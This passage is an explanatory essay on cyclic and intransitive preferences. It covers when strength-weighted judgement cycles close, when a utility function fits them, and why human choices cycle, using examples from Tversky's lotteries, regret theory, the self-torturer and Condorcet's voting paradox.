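| A ≺ B, B ≺ C, A ≺ C | yes | yes | yes | changes nothing |
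| A ≺ B, B ≺ C | no | yes | yes | adds A ≺ C |
| A ~ B, B ~ C, A ≺ C | no | no | yes | ties all three |
| A ≺ B, B ≺ C, C ≺ A | no | no | no | ties all three |

In the second row, the person has not compared A with C. Her judgements are not transitive, but they don't conflict, and the numbers 0, 1 and 2 are consistent with all of them. A list of judgements is normally like this before anyone has worked out what follows from it.

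A relation that ranks every pair is consistent exactly when it is transitive. Suppose x ≾ y and y ≾ z. If x ≾ z failed, completeness would give z ≺ x, and the cycle through x, y and z would contain a strict preference, which consistency rules out.

The third row has only one strict preference, so it can't contain a strict cycle. But it does contain the cycle C ≾ B ≾ A ≺ C. A utility function would have to give A and B the same number, B and C the same number, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible.

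People can easily make judgements like these. Bossert and Suzumura mention Duncan Luce's 1956 example about sugar in coffee. Someone who likes sweet coffee may not be able to taste the difference between two cups that differ by one grain of sugar. If she calls every such pair a tie, a chain of ties connects a cup with no sugar to a very sweet one, which she strictly prefers. The closure then makes her indifferent between all the cups. Gorno and Monteiro acknowledge that their theorem excludes complete preferences of this type.

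If we record the pairs she can't tell apart as blanks instead of ties, the only comparisons left are her strict preferences for noticeably sweeter cups. These are consistent because she always prefers the cup with more sugar, and ranking the cups by amount of sugar extends them. But leaving the other pairs blank treats her as having no view about cups that she may in fact find equally good.

Bossert and Suzumura also argue that consistency is exactly what protects someone from a money pump. They quote Howard Raiffa's 1968 story of Mr Jones, who owns property A but prefers C to A, B to C and A to B. An estate agent offers him each swap in turn for a small premium, and he ends up owning A again but with less money.

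The argument is less convincing when the cycle contains ties. In the third row of the table, someone who holds C must swap it for B, and then B for A, before she will pay to exchange A for C, and she has no positive reason to make either swap. Bossert and Suzumura assume that she will accept any option at least as good as the one she has. Conversely, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that when outcomes are certain, consistent preferences can never force a person into a sure loss, even if she doesn't look ahead. This requires her to reject any option strictly worse than another on offer, and then any option tied with a rejected one.

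### Can a smaller change remove the cycle?

The transitive closure of the woman's judgements about the six cities ties cities she never compared, such as Sydney and Perth. Bossert and Suzumura define a smaller repair, the consistent closure, which adds x ≾ y only if a chain leads from x to y and y ≾ x is already on the list. It ties the 6 neighbouring pairs and leaves the other 9 unranked. It is the smallest consistent relation that contains her judgements, but it still keeps none of her strict preferences.

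Acyclicity has no such smallest repair. In the cycle A ≺ B ≺ C ≺ A, turning any one of the three preferences into a tie makes the relation acyclic, but nothing in the relation determines which one to choose. Even then, no utility function could represent the result, because the other two preferences in the cycle would still be strict.

If one judgement is deleted, a utility function can fit the rest, but the ranking depends on which one is deleted. Without C ≺ A, the order from worst to best is A, B, C. Without A ≺ B it is B, C, A, and without B ≺ C it is C, A, B. The same is true of the 100 options if she compared only neighbours before adding the last judgement. Deleting any one of the 100 judgements leaves a strict ranking that fits the other 99. The direction of her preferences gives no reason to delete the judgement she made last, though their strengths might.

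## When is a cycle closed, and why does that decide whether a utility function fits?

A utility function can exactly reproduce the stated strengths if and only if every cycle is closed, meaning that its signed strengths sum to zero. A strict cycle is never closed, because its strengths are all positive and so is their sum.

### Triples and their reverses

Holmes starts from a list of triples (x, y, g), each meaning that someone prefers x to y with strength g. If she slightly prefers cats to dogs and strongly prefers dogs to snakes, the list might contain (cats, dogs, 1) and (dogs, snakes, 2). She doesn't have to compare every pair.

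For each triple (x, y, g), Holmes adds its reverse, (y, x, −g). A cycle is then a finite sequence of triples in which each triple begins at the option where the previous one ended, and the last ends where the first began.

Without the reverses, some contradictions would not show up as cycles. Suppose a woman prefers A to B by 1 and B to D by 1, but also prefers A to C by 2 and C to D by 2. If we only move from better to worse, we never get back to A, so there is no cycle. Yet A is 2 above D by one route and 4 above it by the other. With the reverses, we can go down from A to D through B and back up through C, and the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 − 2 = −2, not 0. *On Spectra of T-Gain Digraphs* (2026) has an example of the same shape, with rotations in place of strengths. It has no one-way cycles, so checking only those would find no contradiction, but no assignment of values to the four points fits.

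### Transitive but not closed

Now suppose she prefers A to B by 1 and B to C by 1, and consider three possible answers about A and C.

| Third judgement | Order | Sum from A to B to C to A | What a utility function can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C by 2 | transitive | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | the order and the strengths |
| A over C by 1 | transitive | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | the order only |
| C over A by 1 | strict cycle | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | neither |

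In the first row, the utilities 2, 1 and 0 give the right difference for every pair. In the second row they still give the right order, but no three numbers can give the right differences, because the two steps from A to C add up to 2 and she has put the whole distance at 1. Non-closure is therefore broader than intransitivity, and checking her answers only for circular preferences would reveal the problem in the third row but miss the one in the second.

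The problem in the second row may come from the scale rather than from her. Suppose a survey asks only which of two options she prefers and scores every answer as 1. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that the sum around three options is then 1 or 3, ignoring the sign, and never 0. A woman whose utilities were 2, 1 and 0 would still be in the second row, because the survey gave her no way to say that the gap between A and C was larger than the other two.

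Closure also depends on the numbers assigned to her words. Suppose she slightly prefers A to B, slightly prefers B to C and clearly prefers A to C. If "slightly" counts as 1 and "clearly" as 2, the cycle closes. If "clearly" counts as 3, it fails to close by 1. Multiplying every strength by ten doesn't change which cycles close, but changing the ratio between "slightly" and "clearly" does. A test for strict cycles doesn't depend on these numbers.

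### The proof

One direction is short. If a utility function U reproduces her strengths, then s(x, y) = U(x) − U(y) for every pair she compared. Going from x to y to z and back to x, the strengths sum to

[U(x) − U(y)] + [U(y) − U(z)] + [U(z) − U(x)] = 0.

In a cycle of any length, each utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the terms cancel. Changes in altitude cancel in the same way on a walk that ends where it started.

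For the other direction, suppose that every cycle is closed and that chains of comparisons connect all the options. We can then build U:

1. Choose any option r and set U(r) = 0.
2. For any other option x, choose a path of comparisons from x to r, and let U(x) be the sum of the strengths along it.
3. The choice of path makes no difference. If P and Q are two paths from x to r, then going out along P and back along Q is a cycle. The way back uses the reverse triples, so the cycle's sum is the total for P minus the total for Q. Since the cycle is closed, the two totals are equal.
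4. U reproduces every stated strength. If she prefers x to y by g, one path from x to r goes first to y and then follows y's path. Its total is g + U(y). By step 3 this must equal U(x), so U(x) − U(y) = g.

Only step 3 of the proof requires closed cycles. In the second row of the table, with C as the fixed option, A would get a utility of 1 by the direct path and 2 by the path through B.

Holmes reached the same result in two stages, first filling in a strength for every pair of options and then converting the strengths into utilities. The underlying fact is much older, and Bozóki and Tsyganok (2017), in *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean*, relate it to Kirchhoff's voltage law, by which the signed voltage differences around any loop in a circuit sum to zero. In an example from trade, Jiang and colleagues use the logarithm of an exchange rate as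 the strength. If every good can be exchanged for every other, a single list of prices can account for all the rates only if trading one good for a second, and the second for a third, always gives the same amount as trading the first for the third directly.

### How many utility functions fit?

Suppose U and V both reproduce her strengths. For any pair x and y that she compared, U(x) − U(y) = V(x) − V(y), so U(x) − V(x) = U(y) − V(y). The gap between U and V is therefore the same at both options. A component is a set of options that chains of comparisons connect to one another but to nothing else. Since the gap stays the same along each chain, it is the same throughout a component. Her strengths therefore determine the utilities within a component except for the choice of where to put zero.

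The utilities in one component can all be shifted by any constant relative to those in another. Suppose the woman choosing between jobs has given strengths that put clerk at 0, baker at 1, and teacher and nurse at 2. She also prefers pilot to sailor by 3, but has compared neither with the other four jobs. Sailor can then have any utility c, as long as pilot has c + 3. Both new jobs rank above the other four if c is 10 and below them if c is −10, while if c is 0, sailor ties with clerk and pilot ranks highest.

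Holmes's second claim is that k components leave k − 1 of these free shifts that affect how options compare, because shifting all the components together changes nothing. Furtado and Johnson (2025), in *Completions of pairwise comparison data that minimize the triad measure of inconsistency*, find the same freedom when people state ratios ("twice as good") instead of differences. In that case, all the comparisons between two components can be multiplied by any one positive factor.

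If there is only one component, the strengths determine every comparison, which may be more than she wants. In her original preorder, teaching and baking were each better than clerking but incomparable with each other. Once she says that teaching beats clerking by 2 and baking beats clerking by 1, closure implies that teaching beats baking by 1, although she has never compared them. More generally, Bozóki and Tsyganok point out that a consistent but incomplete list of comparisons has exactly one consistent completion if the comparisons are connected.

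If she thinks about teaching and baking for a long time and still can't rank them, it was probably a mistake to put her two comparisons with clerking on the same scale, since one may have been about the holidays and the other about the work itself. A preorder can leave two options unranked even when both are better than a third, but closed strengths can do so only if the two options are in different components.

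### Enrichment over an ordered group

Holmes calls a complete set of strengths that fit together a "categorical preference", and defines it as a category enriched over an ordered group. An ordered group is a system of quantities that can be added, subtracted and compared, such as the integers. A category is a collection of objects with arrows between them, and in an enriched category each pair of objects has a value in place of its arrows. *Taking Categories Seriously* (Lawvere, 2005), which Holmes recommends for the details, covers two simpler cases. If the only values are true and false, the result is a preorder. If the values are non-negative numbers, the result is a kind of distance, in which going from a to c directly is never longer than going through b. With signed strengths, the same rule makes s(x, z) no larger than s(x, y) + s(y, z). The rule also applies when going from z back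 to x through y, where every strength changes sign, so s(x, z) can't be smaller either. The two must therefore be equal, which means that the cycle through x, y and z is closed.

Strengths in an ordered group don't have to be ordinary numbers. Pivato (2012), in *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders*, describes such a group as the minimum structure needed for a utility whose differences are meaningful, and gives lists of numbers in dictionary order as one example. Suppose someone who always puts pay before free time states each strength as a pair of numbers, the difference in pay followed by the difference in free time. Both differences sum to zero around any cycle, so all her cycles close. But if there is no limit to the free time a job can offer, no real-valued utility function fits, because one point of pay would have to be worth more than any number of points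 of free time, all of equal positive value. This is true even if every score is a whole number, although a utility function can then represent her order alone. Holmes excludes such cases by assuming that the group is Archimedean, which means that enough copies of any positive strength add up to more than any other strength.

### Checking a list of strengths

It isn't necessary to go through every cycle. The construction of U suggests a quicker procedure:

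1. In each component, give one option a utility of 0. Then bring in the other options one at a time, using a single comparison with an option already in place to set each new utility. These comparisons form a spanning tree, a network that reaches every option and contains no loops.
2. For each comparison not in the tree, check the stated strength against the difference between the two utilities.

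If the comparisons outside the tree all agree with U, then U reproduces the whole list, so every cycle is closed. If one disagrees, it forms a cycle with the path through the tree between its two options, and the differences around that cycle add up to the amount of the disagreement instead of zero.

Suppose the woman gives strengths for all six pairs of the original four jobs:

| Comparison | Stated strength | Use | Difference in utility |
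|---|---|---|---|
| teacher over clerk | 2 | tree | 2 |
| baker over clerk | 1 | tree | 1 |
| nurse over teacher | 0 | tree | 0 |
| teacher over baker | 1 | check | 1 |
| nurse over clerk | 2 | check | 2 |
| nurse over baker | 2 | check | 1 |

If we set clerk at 0, the first three comparisons put teacher at 2, baker at 1 and nurse at 2. The next two are consistent with these numbers, but the last isn't. The cycle from nurse to baker to clerk to teacher and back to nurse sums to 2 + 1 − 2 + 0 = 1.

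A failing cycle doesn't by itself show which judgement is at fault. *Topological Sheaves of Irreducibility* (2026) proves that if a failing cycle visits each option only once, deleting any one of its comparisons lets numbers fit the rest of that cycle. Looking at several cycles together can narrow down the candidates. Among the four jobs, the two triangles that include the comparison of nursing with baking both miss by 1, and the other two close. Deleting that comparison lets a utility function fit the other five, and no other single deletion does, which is a good reason to ask her about nursing and baking again. If she stands by all six answers, a utility function can only approximate them, although a function that takes two options at a time could record them exactly.

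If there are n options in k components and she has made m comparisons, the tree uses n − k of them and leaves m − n + k to check. Each remaining comparison forms one cycle with the tree, and together these cycles are a cycle basis, a minimal set that generates all the others. For 100 options and all 4,950 pairs, 99 comparisons build the utilities and 4,851 remain to check. Checking every cycle would instead mean checking 161,700 triangles and far more cycles of other lengths. *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (2022) uses the same shortcut to test whether data on people's choices fit a model of costly attention.

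When she has compared every pair, it is enough to check triangles. We can build the tree by linking every option directly to r, and then each remaining comparison forms a triangle with r. When some comparisons are missing, every triangle may close while a longer cycle fails. Furtado and Johnson give an example with four options and ratios:

- The first option is twice as good as the second.
- The second is a third as good as the third.
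- The third is five times as good as the fourth.
- The first is four times as good as the fourth.

The first three ratios multiply to 10/3, not 4. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into strengths, and the cycle of four fails to close by log 4 − log(10/3) = log 1.2. No three of the options have all been compared with one another, so there is no triangle to check for the inconsistency. Furtado and Johnson also prove that checking triangles is enough when every cycle of four or more options has a shortcut, meaning a comparison between two options that are not neighbours in the cycle.

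### Asking only for a margin

We may not need a utility function to reproduce the strengths exactly. We could require only that the preferred option x lead y by at least a stated positive margin m, so that U(x) − U(y) ≥ m. This requirement has no reverse, because it sets no minimum for U(y) − U(x). A utility function can meet a finite list of these requirements exactly when no cycle of them has a positive total margin.

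No utility function fits if the margins around a cycle have a positive total. Adding up the inequalities around the cycle cancels the utilities on the left, which leaves 0 ≥ the total of the margins.

If no cycle has a positive total, we can define U using longest paths, which *Loop unrolling of UCA models* (2022) uses to solve systems of this kind. Let U(x) be the largest total of margins along any chain of demands that starts at x, counting the empty chain, whose total is 0. A largest total exists because going around a cycle never increases the total, so we need only consider the finitely many chains that don't repeat an option. If x must lead y by m, one chain from x goes to y and then follows the best chain from there, so U(x) is at least m + U(y), as required. Standard algorithms, which *Global Difference Constraint Propagation for Constraint Programming* (2026) describes, either return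 suitable numbers or find a cycle that rules them out.

If every margin is positive, any cycle of demands has a positive total, so the condition is that there are no strict cycles. The transitive judgements that missed by 1 now pass, because with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, A's utility exceeds C's by 2, and she asked for at least 1. The strict cycle fails however small the margins are. If the list also includes demands with a margin of zero, for options that are only "at least as good", the condition becomes Suzumura consistency from the previous section, which allows a cycle of ties but not a cycle containing a strict preference.

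The weaker demand allows utilities to differ by more than she stated. She put A above C by 1, but these utilities put it above by 2. If she objects, we can add a ceiling by using a negative margin. "A leads C by at most 1" means U(C) − U(A) ≥ −1. The cycle from A to B to C to A then has a total of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is positive, so no utility function meets all the demands. Stating a strength exactly sets a floor and a ceiling at the same number. Every cycle then runs in both directions, with totals that are negatives of each other. A positive total in either direction would make the demands conflict, so both totals must be zero for a utility function to fit, which is Holmes's condition again.

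## Why do people's judgements form cycles that do not close?

If a person gave each option a value of its own and reported the differences between those values, every cycle would close. But people often compare two options side by side, and how much a feature of one option matters can depend on what the other offers. They may also draw on a different memory or concern for each comparison, or have to answer on a scale too short to express large differences.

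### Ignoring small differences

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) presents five lotteries for which a sensible-looking rule produces a cycle of preferences. Each lottery pays a prize if a spinner stops on the black part of a disc, and nothing otherwise.

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
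| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Suppose a woman cares more about the chance of winning than about the prize, but ignores differences in chance of 2/24 or less because she can hardly see them on the disc. If the chances differ by more than 2/24, she prefers the lottery with the better chance. Otherwise she prefers the one with the larger prize.

- The chances for a and b differ by 1/24, so she goes by the prize and prefers a.
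- The chances for b and d differ by 2/24, which is not above the threshold, so she goes by the prize again and prefers b.
- The chances for a and d differ by 3/24, so she goes by the chance of winning and prefers d.

She therefore prefers a to b, b to d and d to a. The two differences she ignored add up to one that is too large for her to ignore. Tversky calls this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It resembles the earlier preference for pay first and free time second, except that the second attribute now decides near ties as well as exact ones.

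With this threshold, five of the ten possible sets of three lotteries form a cycle. With a threshold of 1/24 or 3/24, three sets do. There would be no cycles with a threshold of 0, because she would always go by the chance of winning, or with 4/24, because she would always go by the prize.

It's easy to see why someone would use such a rule. Tversky describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are imprecise. The employer treats candidates within three points of each other as equally bright and picks the more experienced one. A student in the lottery experiment described his choices in much the same way. When the interviewer asked whether this could make them intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

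### Weighing differences

The threshold rule discards information, but a person can produce the same cycle while using all of it. In Tversky's additive difference model, she takes the difference between two options on each attribute, decides how much of an advantage or disadvantage it is, and adds up the results. The strength of her preference for x over y is then

s(x, y) = φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)).

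Here uᵢ(x) is the value of x on attribute i, and φᵢ(δ) is the weight of a difference δ. A difference counts equally in both directions, so φᵢ(−δ) = −φᵢ(δ) and s(y, x) = −s(x, y).

If doubling a difference always doubles its weight, each φᵢ is linear. Her strengths of preference are then differences between weighted sums of the attributes, and every cycle closes. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this is the only case in which the model guarantees transitive preferences. With two attributes, the functions can be curved but must have the same shape, so that φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive t. With one attribute, her preferences are always transitive. The threshold rule is an extreme case where one function is flat near zero and then jumps.

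Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, fit a simple version of the model to the five lotteries. If two lotteries are k rows apart in the table, the strength of preference for the one with the larger prize is a₀ + a₁k. With a₀ = 2.5 and a₁ = −1, a beats b by 1.5, b beats d by 0.5, and d beats a by 0.5, since the formula gives −0.5 for a against d. The strengths around this cycle sum to 2.5. The prize outweighs the chance of winning when the lotteries are close in the table, but the chance counts for relatively more as they move apart.

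In fact, every set of three lotteries misses by the same amount. If the first is m rows from the second and the second is n rows from the third, the sum is

(a₀ + a₁m) + (a₀ + a₁n) − (a₀ + a₁(m + n)) = a₀.

The cycles close only if a₀ = 0, whether or not her preferences are transitive. For example, with the formula 5 − k she always prefers the larger prize, so her preferences are transitive, but every set of three still fails to close, by 5.

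The formula 2.5 − k approximately describes the choices of one of Tversky's students, who chose between each pair 20 times. He chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over d 65 per cent and d over a 55 per cent. Ranyard and colleagues measure the strength of a preference by the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over the other. On that scale, the choice probabilities they fit to this student give almost exactly 2.5 − k. However, researchers disagree about how much of such data is noise.

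Tversky gives several reasons why people might compare options attribute by attribute. It is easier to say which of two candidates is more intelligent than to combine one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability into a single score. Someone choosing between two houses can let a difference in style cancel a difference in location, and then only has to decide whether the larger house is worth the extra money. Tversky also expected voters to be more likely to compare candidates issue by issue if a campaign takes up each issue in turn than if each candidate appears alone and presents a whole programme. If he is right, the same person's cycles might close in one survey and not in another that presents the options differently.

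### Counting attributes

A cruder method is to prefer whichever option is better on more attributes. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, designed these three health prospects so that the method would produce a cycle:

| Prospect | Risk of immediate death | Further years of life if she survives | Days with migraine per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 15 | 1 |
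| B | 33% | 20 | 0 |
| C | 13% | 30 | 2 |

B beats A on years and migraine, C beats B on years and risk, and A beats C on risk and migraine. If a preference's strength is the number of attributes won minus the number lost, each preference has a strength of 1 and the strengths around the cycle sum to 3.

The method treats a 33 per cent risk of death as no more important than one day of migraine, so few people are likely to use it here. Only one of the 98 students in the main test gave this cycle.

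The philosopher Johanna Thoma has a more plausible example, which Edward, in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, describes. She is choosing between three apartments:

- Apartment A has 40 square metres, a view of a garden and a 5-minute commute.
- Apartment B has 70 square metres, a view of a lake and woods, and a 60-minute commute.
- Apartment C has 100 square metres, a view of a brick wall and a 30-minute commute.

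In Thoma's example, a person prefers apartment B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and commute, and A to C for its commute and view. The preferred apartment is better on two of the three attributes each time, but Thoma defends the choices by saying that the two advantages outweigh the one disadvantage, not by counting attributes. A person could therefore give the same answers by counting attributes or by weighing differences non-linearly, and the answers alone wouldn't show which method she had used.

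### Regret and salience

People may also value an outcome differently depending on what they would have got from the other option. According to regret theory, someone choosing between two gambles considers how she will feel if the one she turned down would have paid more. Loomes and Sugden acknowledge in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* that this can make pairwise choices intransitive.

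Schmidt and Stolpe give an example from an earlier experiment, with payoffs that depend on which of three states occurs:

| State | Probability | P | Q | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Suppose large differences in payoff count for more than their size, because missing out on a large amount is especially painful. One simple way to represent this is to square each difference, keep its sign, and average over the states:

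- s(P, Q) = −0.4 × 2.5² + 0.3 × 4.5² − 0.3 × 2² = 2.375
- s(Q, Z) = 0.4 × 5² − 0.3 × 2² − 0.3 × 2² = 7.6
- s(Z, P) = −0.4 × 2.5² − 0.3 × 2.5² + 0.3 × 4² = 0.425

All three strengths are positive, so she prefers P to Q, Q to Z and Z to P, and the strengths sum to 10.4. In state 2, P's payoff of 7.5 gives it a squared advantage of 20.25 over Q but only 6.25 over Z. Without the squaring, the strengths would be −0.25, 0.8 and −0.55, which sum to zero. She would then rank the gambles by average payoff, with Q first, P second and Z last. In the experiment, 28 people showed the predicted cycle and one showed the opposite cycle.

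Salience theory produces similar cycles through attention instead of regret, by assuming that people give more weight to states where the payoffs contrast most. Weighting each payoff difference by its own size would give exactly the squares above, but the theory's measure of contrast is more complicated.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) puts both theories and Tversky's model into one framework. Each assigns a strength of preference to every pair of options, and ordinary utility is a special case of this framework.

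### Answering from memory

Suppose a woman compares restaurants by recalling one visit to each and preferring the one where that visit was better. She recalls a new visit for every comparison. Restaurant A was a 4 on a third of her visits and a 1 on the rest. Restaurant B was a 3 on two thirds of her visits and a 0 on the rest. Restaurant C was always a 2.

She prefers A to B with probability 5/9, B to C with probability 2/3, and C to A with probability 2/3. These three preferences form a cycle, and she has all of them with probability 20/81. The opposite cycle has probability 4/81, so the total chance of a cycle is 8/27. *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2011) proves that no three options give a higher chance under this procedure. The chance of a cycle in one particular direction is never more than 1/4.

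If she also reports the difference between the two visits as a strength, her judgements fail to close twice as often as they form a strict cycle. The strengths for these restaurants sum to zero only if the change in A's score between its two comparisons equals the change in B's. That happens with probability 11/27, so her judgements fail to close with probability 16/27, compared with 8/27 for a strict cycle.

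The bound of 8/27 applies only to three options. Rubinstein and Segal point out that if every option's scores are spread evenly over the same range, the chance that some cycle runs through all the options approaches 1 as the number of options grows.

Memory can also reduce the number of cycles. If she makes the comparisons in order and still remembers the visit from the previous comparison, the maximum falls from 8/27 to 1/4.

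### Many small steps

In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who wears a device that gives him an electric current, with settings from 0 to 1000. According to the blog post *Puzzle of Self Torturer* (2011), he gets $10,000 each time he moves up a setting and can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he prefers each setting to the one below it. But at 1000 he is in excruciating pain, and he would rather be at 0 with no money than at 1000 with $10 million.

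This is a strict cycle of 1,001 judgements. Suppose he prefers each setting to the one below it by 1, and setting 0 to setting 1000 by 500. The strengths of these preferences sum to 1,500 around the cycle. A utility function that rose by 1 at each of the first 250 steps and fell by 1 at each of the other 750 would match his preference for 0 over 1000, but it would reverse 750 of his other judgements.

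The self-torturer resembles the coffee drinker who couldn't taste one extra grain of sugar and the woman comparing lotteries. Neighbouring settings would tie if he considered only the pain, and the money breaks every tie in favour of the higher setting. The cycle doesn't have to run from 0 to 1000. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) suggests that he might prefer 51 to 4 and 103 to 51 for the money, but not 103 to 4. This would happen if he ignored any increase in pain of fewer than, say, 60 settings.

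One could reply that the self-torturer is wrong about some of the steps. *Puzzle of Self Torturer* notes that two settings can feel different even if he can't tell them apart. Some steps must add pain that he doesn't notice, because if every setting felt exactly like the next, 0 would feel exactly like 1000. He may therefore be accepting money for steps that are not worth it. But he can't identify those steps by comparing neighbouring settings, so he may go on giving the same answers even if he accepts this argument.

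Quinn thought most people are like the self-torturer in one way or another. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found a similar pattern in two sets of data on choices between lotteries. In the most frequent cycles, people accepted a series of small changes and then undid them all in one large change. For example, they repeatedly gave up a little of the prize for a slightly better chance of winning, and then gave up a large part of that chance to get the original prize back. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to that of a, b and d, as one would expect if people were ignoring small differences in the prize rather than in the probability.

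### Several mental models

Armstrong's partial preferences, each drawn from one of a person's mental models, suggest another source of cycles. Two models can rank the same pair in opposite ways. Their rankings can also combine into a cycle even when they don't conflict on any single pair.

The example in *Partial preferences and models* of choosing how to get home can be extended by adding a bus. When a woman thinks about her health, she prefers running to walking by 1. When she thinks about how much she enjoys the evening air, she prefers walking to the bus by 1. When she thinks about how tired she is, she prefers the bus to running by 2. Each of these models contains only one comparison, so none is inconsistent, but together they form a cycle that sums to 4. Deleting a comparison would break the cycle, but it would also remove everything she had said about her health, her enjoyment or her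 tiredness.

The numbers in this cycle may not be on the same scale. In discussing *Toy model piece #1*, Armstrong assumed that all comparisons within one partial preference have the same weight, and that a much weaker comparison belongs in a separate partial preference with a low weight. A preference of 1 for health and a preference of 2 for comfort can then be compared only if someone has decided how much each model should count.

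It can be hard to tell which models an answer came from. In *Simple and composite partial preferences*, Armstrong asks himself whether he would give up a life to save a valuable relic from a burning cathedral. His answer combines several simpler judgements, including one about how much people would enjoy the cathedral without the relic. If asked about a different relic, he might combine different ones.

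*Toy model piece 2* distinguishes short-distance preferences from long-distance ones. The self-torturer's judgements divide in the same way. He compares neighbouring settings by thinking about money, but compares setting 0 with setting 1000 by thinking about pain.

A person might instead have several complete rankings in mind and consult one at random for each question. Suppose she is equally likely to use the ranking A over B over C, the ranking B over C over A, or the ranking C over A over B. She then prefers A to B with probability 2/3, and likewise B to C and C to A. The chance of a cycle is 8/27 + 1/27 = 1/3, which Rubinstein and Segal prove is the maximum for this procedure. This maximum is slightly higher than the one for someone who recalls individual visits.

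### Strengths that don't add up

A rating scale can stop cycles from closing even when a person's ranking is consistent. Suppose her utilities for A, B and C are 13, 6 and 0, and a survey asks her to rate the strength of each preference from 0 to 10. She rates her preference for A over B as 7 and for B over C as 6. Her preference for A over C is 13, but the highest rating she can give is 10, so the cycle sums to 7 + 6 − 10 = 3 instead of 0.

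If we know that the scale has a ceiling, we can read the 10 as "at least 10", like the margins in the previous section. The utilities 13, 6 and 0 then meet all three requirements. If we don't know about the ceiling, we can't tell from the three ratings whether the cycle fails to close because of a ceiling or because of a real inconsistency.

Cycles can also fail to close below the ceiling. If she rates each difference by its square root, differences of 4, 9 and 13 become 2, 3 and about 3.6, so the cycle sums to about 2 + 3 − 3.6 = 1.4 instead of zero. Squaring the ratings would close it again. Rounding can also make the sum negative. Two differences of 1.4 are each rounded to 1, but their total of 2.8 is rounded to 3, so the sum is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1.

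Tversky's result for a single attribute covers the first two cases. Her preferences are transitive whatever the shape of φ, as long as it is increasing, but the strengths add up only if φ is linear. (A rating scale with a ceiling stops increasing at 10, so it can also give equal ratings to very large differences of different sizes.)

None of the experiments in this section asked people to rate how much they preferred one option to another, so they don't directly show how often such ratings fail to add up. The closest evidence is how often people made each choice. The student whose strengths were close to 2.5 − k chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent and a over c 70 per cent. These choices are transitive. But if his strengths were differences in utility, measured by log odds as before, he should have chosen a over c about 94 per cent of the time. Instead, he made that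 choice less often than either of the other two. With only 20 choices per pair, chance could explain some of the gap.

### Cycles across people

A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. Edward gives a grim example in which three people vote on how they would prefer to die:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | snake bite | drowning | arrow |
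| 2 | drowning | arrow | snake bite |
| 3 | arrow | snake bite | drowning |

Two of the three people prefer a snake bite to drowning, two prefer drowning to an arrow, and two prefer an arrow to a snake bite, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in the eighteenth century. Apart from the labels, the three rankings are the same as those of the woman who consulted one at random. The arithmetic is also the same as for the three health prospects, with people in place of attributes.

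The cycle arises because counting votes uses only the direction of each person's preference. Suppose instead that each person gives 2 to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third, and the group measures the strength of each preference by the difference in scores and adds up the strengths. Person 1 prefers a snake bite to drowning by 1, person 2 prefers drowning by 2, and person 3 prefers a snake bite by 1, so the total is zero. The other two pairs also total zero, so the group is indifferent between all three options. More generally, if each person's strengths sum to zero around a cycle, the group's strengths do too, and the group's cycle closes. Adding strengths assumes that a strength of 1 means the same for each person, which is hard to establish.

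When one person's judgements form a cycle, we can show it to her and ask whether she wants to change an answer. When one of Tversky's participants saw that his choices between college applicants were intransitive, he said he must have made a mistake somewhere. The cycle in the vote involves no such mistake, and each person could honestly repeat the same answers. A dataset that pools comparisons from many people can contain both kinds of cycle, and we cannot tell them apart unless the dataset records who made each comparison.

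## How much of the cycling in people's choices is more than noise?

Some of the cycling is more than noise, though probably less than a simple count of cycles suggests. People often answer the same question differently on different days, and a single stray answer can create a cycle. Researchers have argued since 1969 about how many cycles would remain without the stray answers.

### One cycle proves little

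Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but gives the wrong answer to any question with probability e. If her only mistake is about A and C, her answers form the cycle A over B over C over A. If she gets that pair right and the other two wrong, they form the opposite cycle. The probability of a cycle is e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e), which is 9 per cent if e is 10 per cent. If she answers at random, it is 25 per cent, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic.

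Some experimenters instead compared how often cycles ran in each direction, but mistakes alone can make one direction more common. The first of the woman's cycles takes one mistake and the second takes two, so at an error rate of 10 per cent the first is nine times as common. The experimenters had reasoned that accidental cycles should run both ways equally often, so a large imbalance, like the 28 cycles to one in the regret experiment described earlier, must reflect real preferences.

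Schmidt and Stolpe find the same problem in a 1998 experiment by Starmer and Sugden, in which 10 people cycled in one direction and 3 in the other. Among the people with transitive answers, 59 were one mistake away from the more common cycle and 18 from the less common one. The two ratios are almost identical, so errors alone could explain the imbalance. In their own experiment, Schmidt and Stolpe adjusted the health prospects until these two groups were about equal in size. Of their 98 students, 6 gave a cycle in one set of three prospects and 8 in the other, with no significant difference between the directions.

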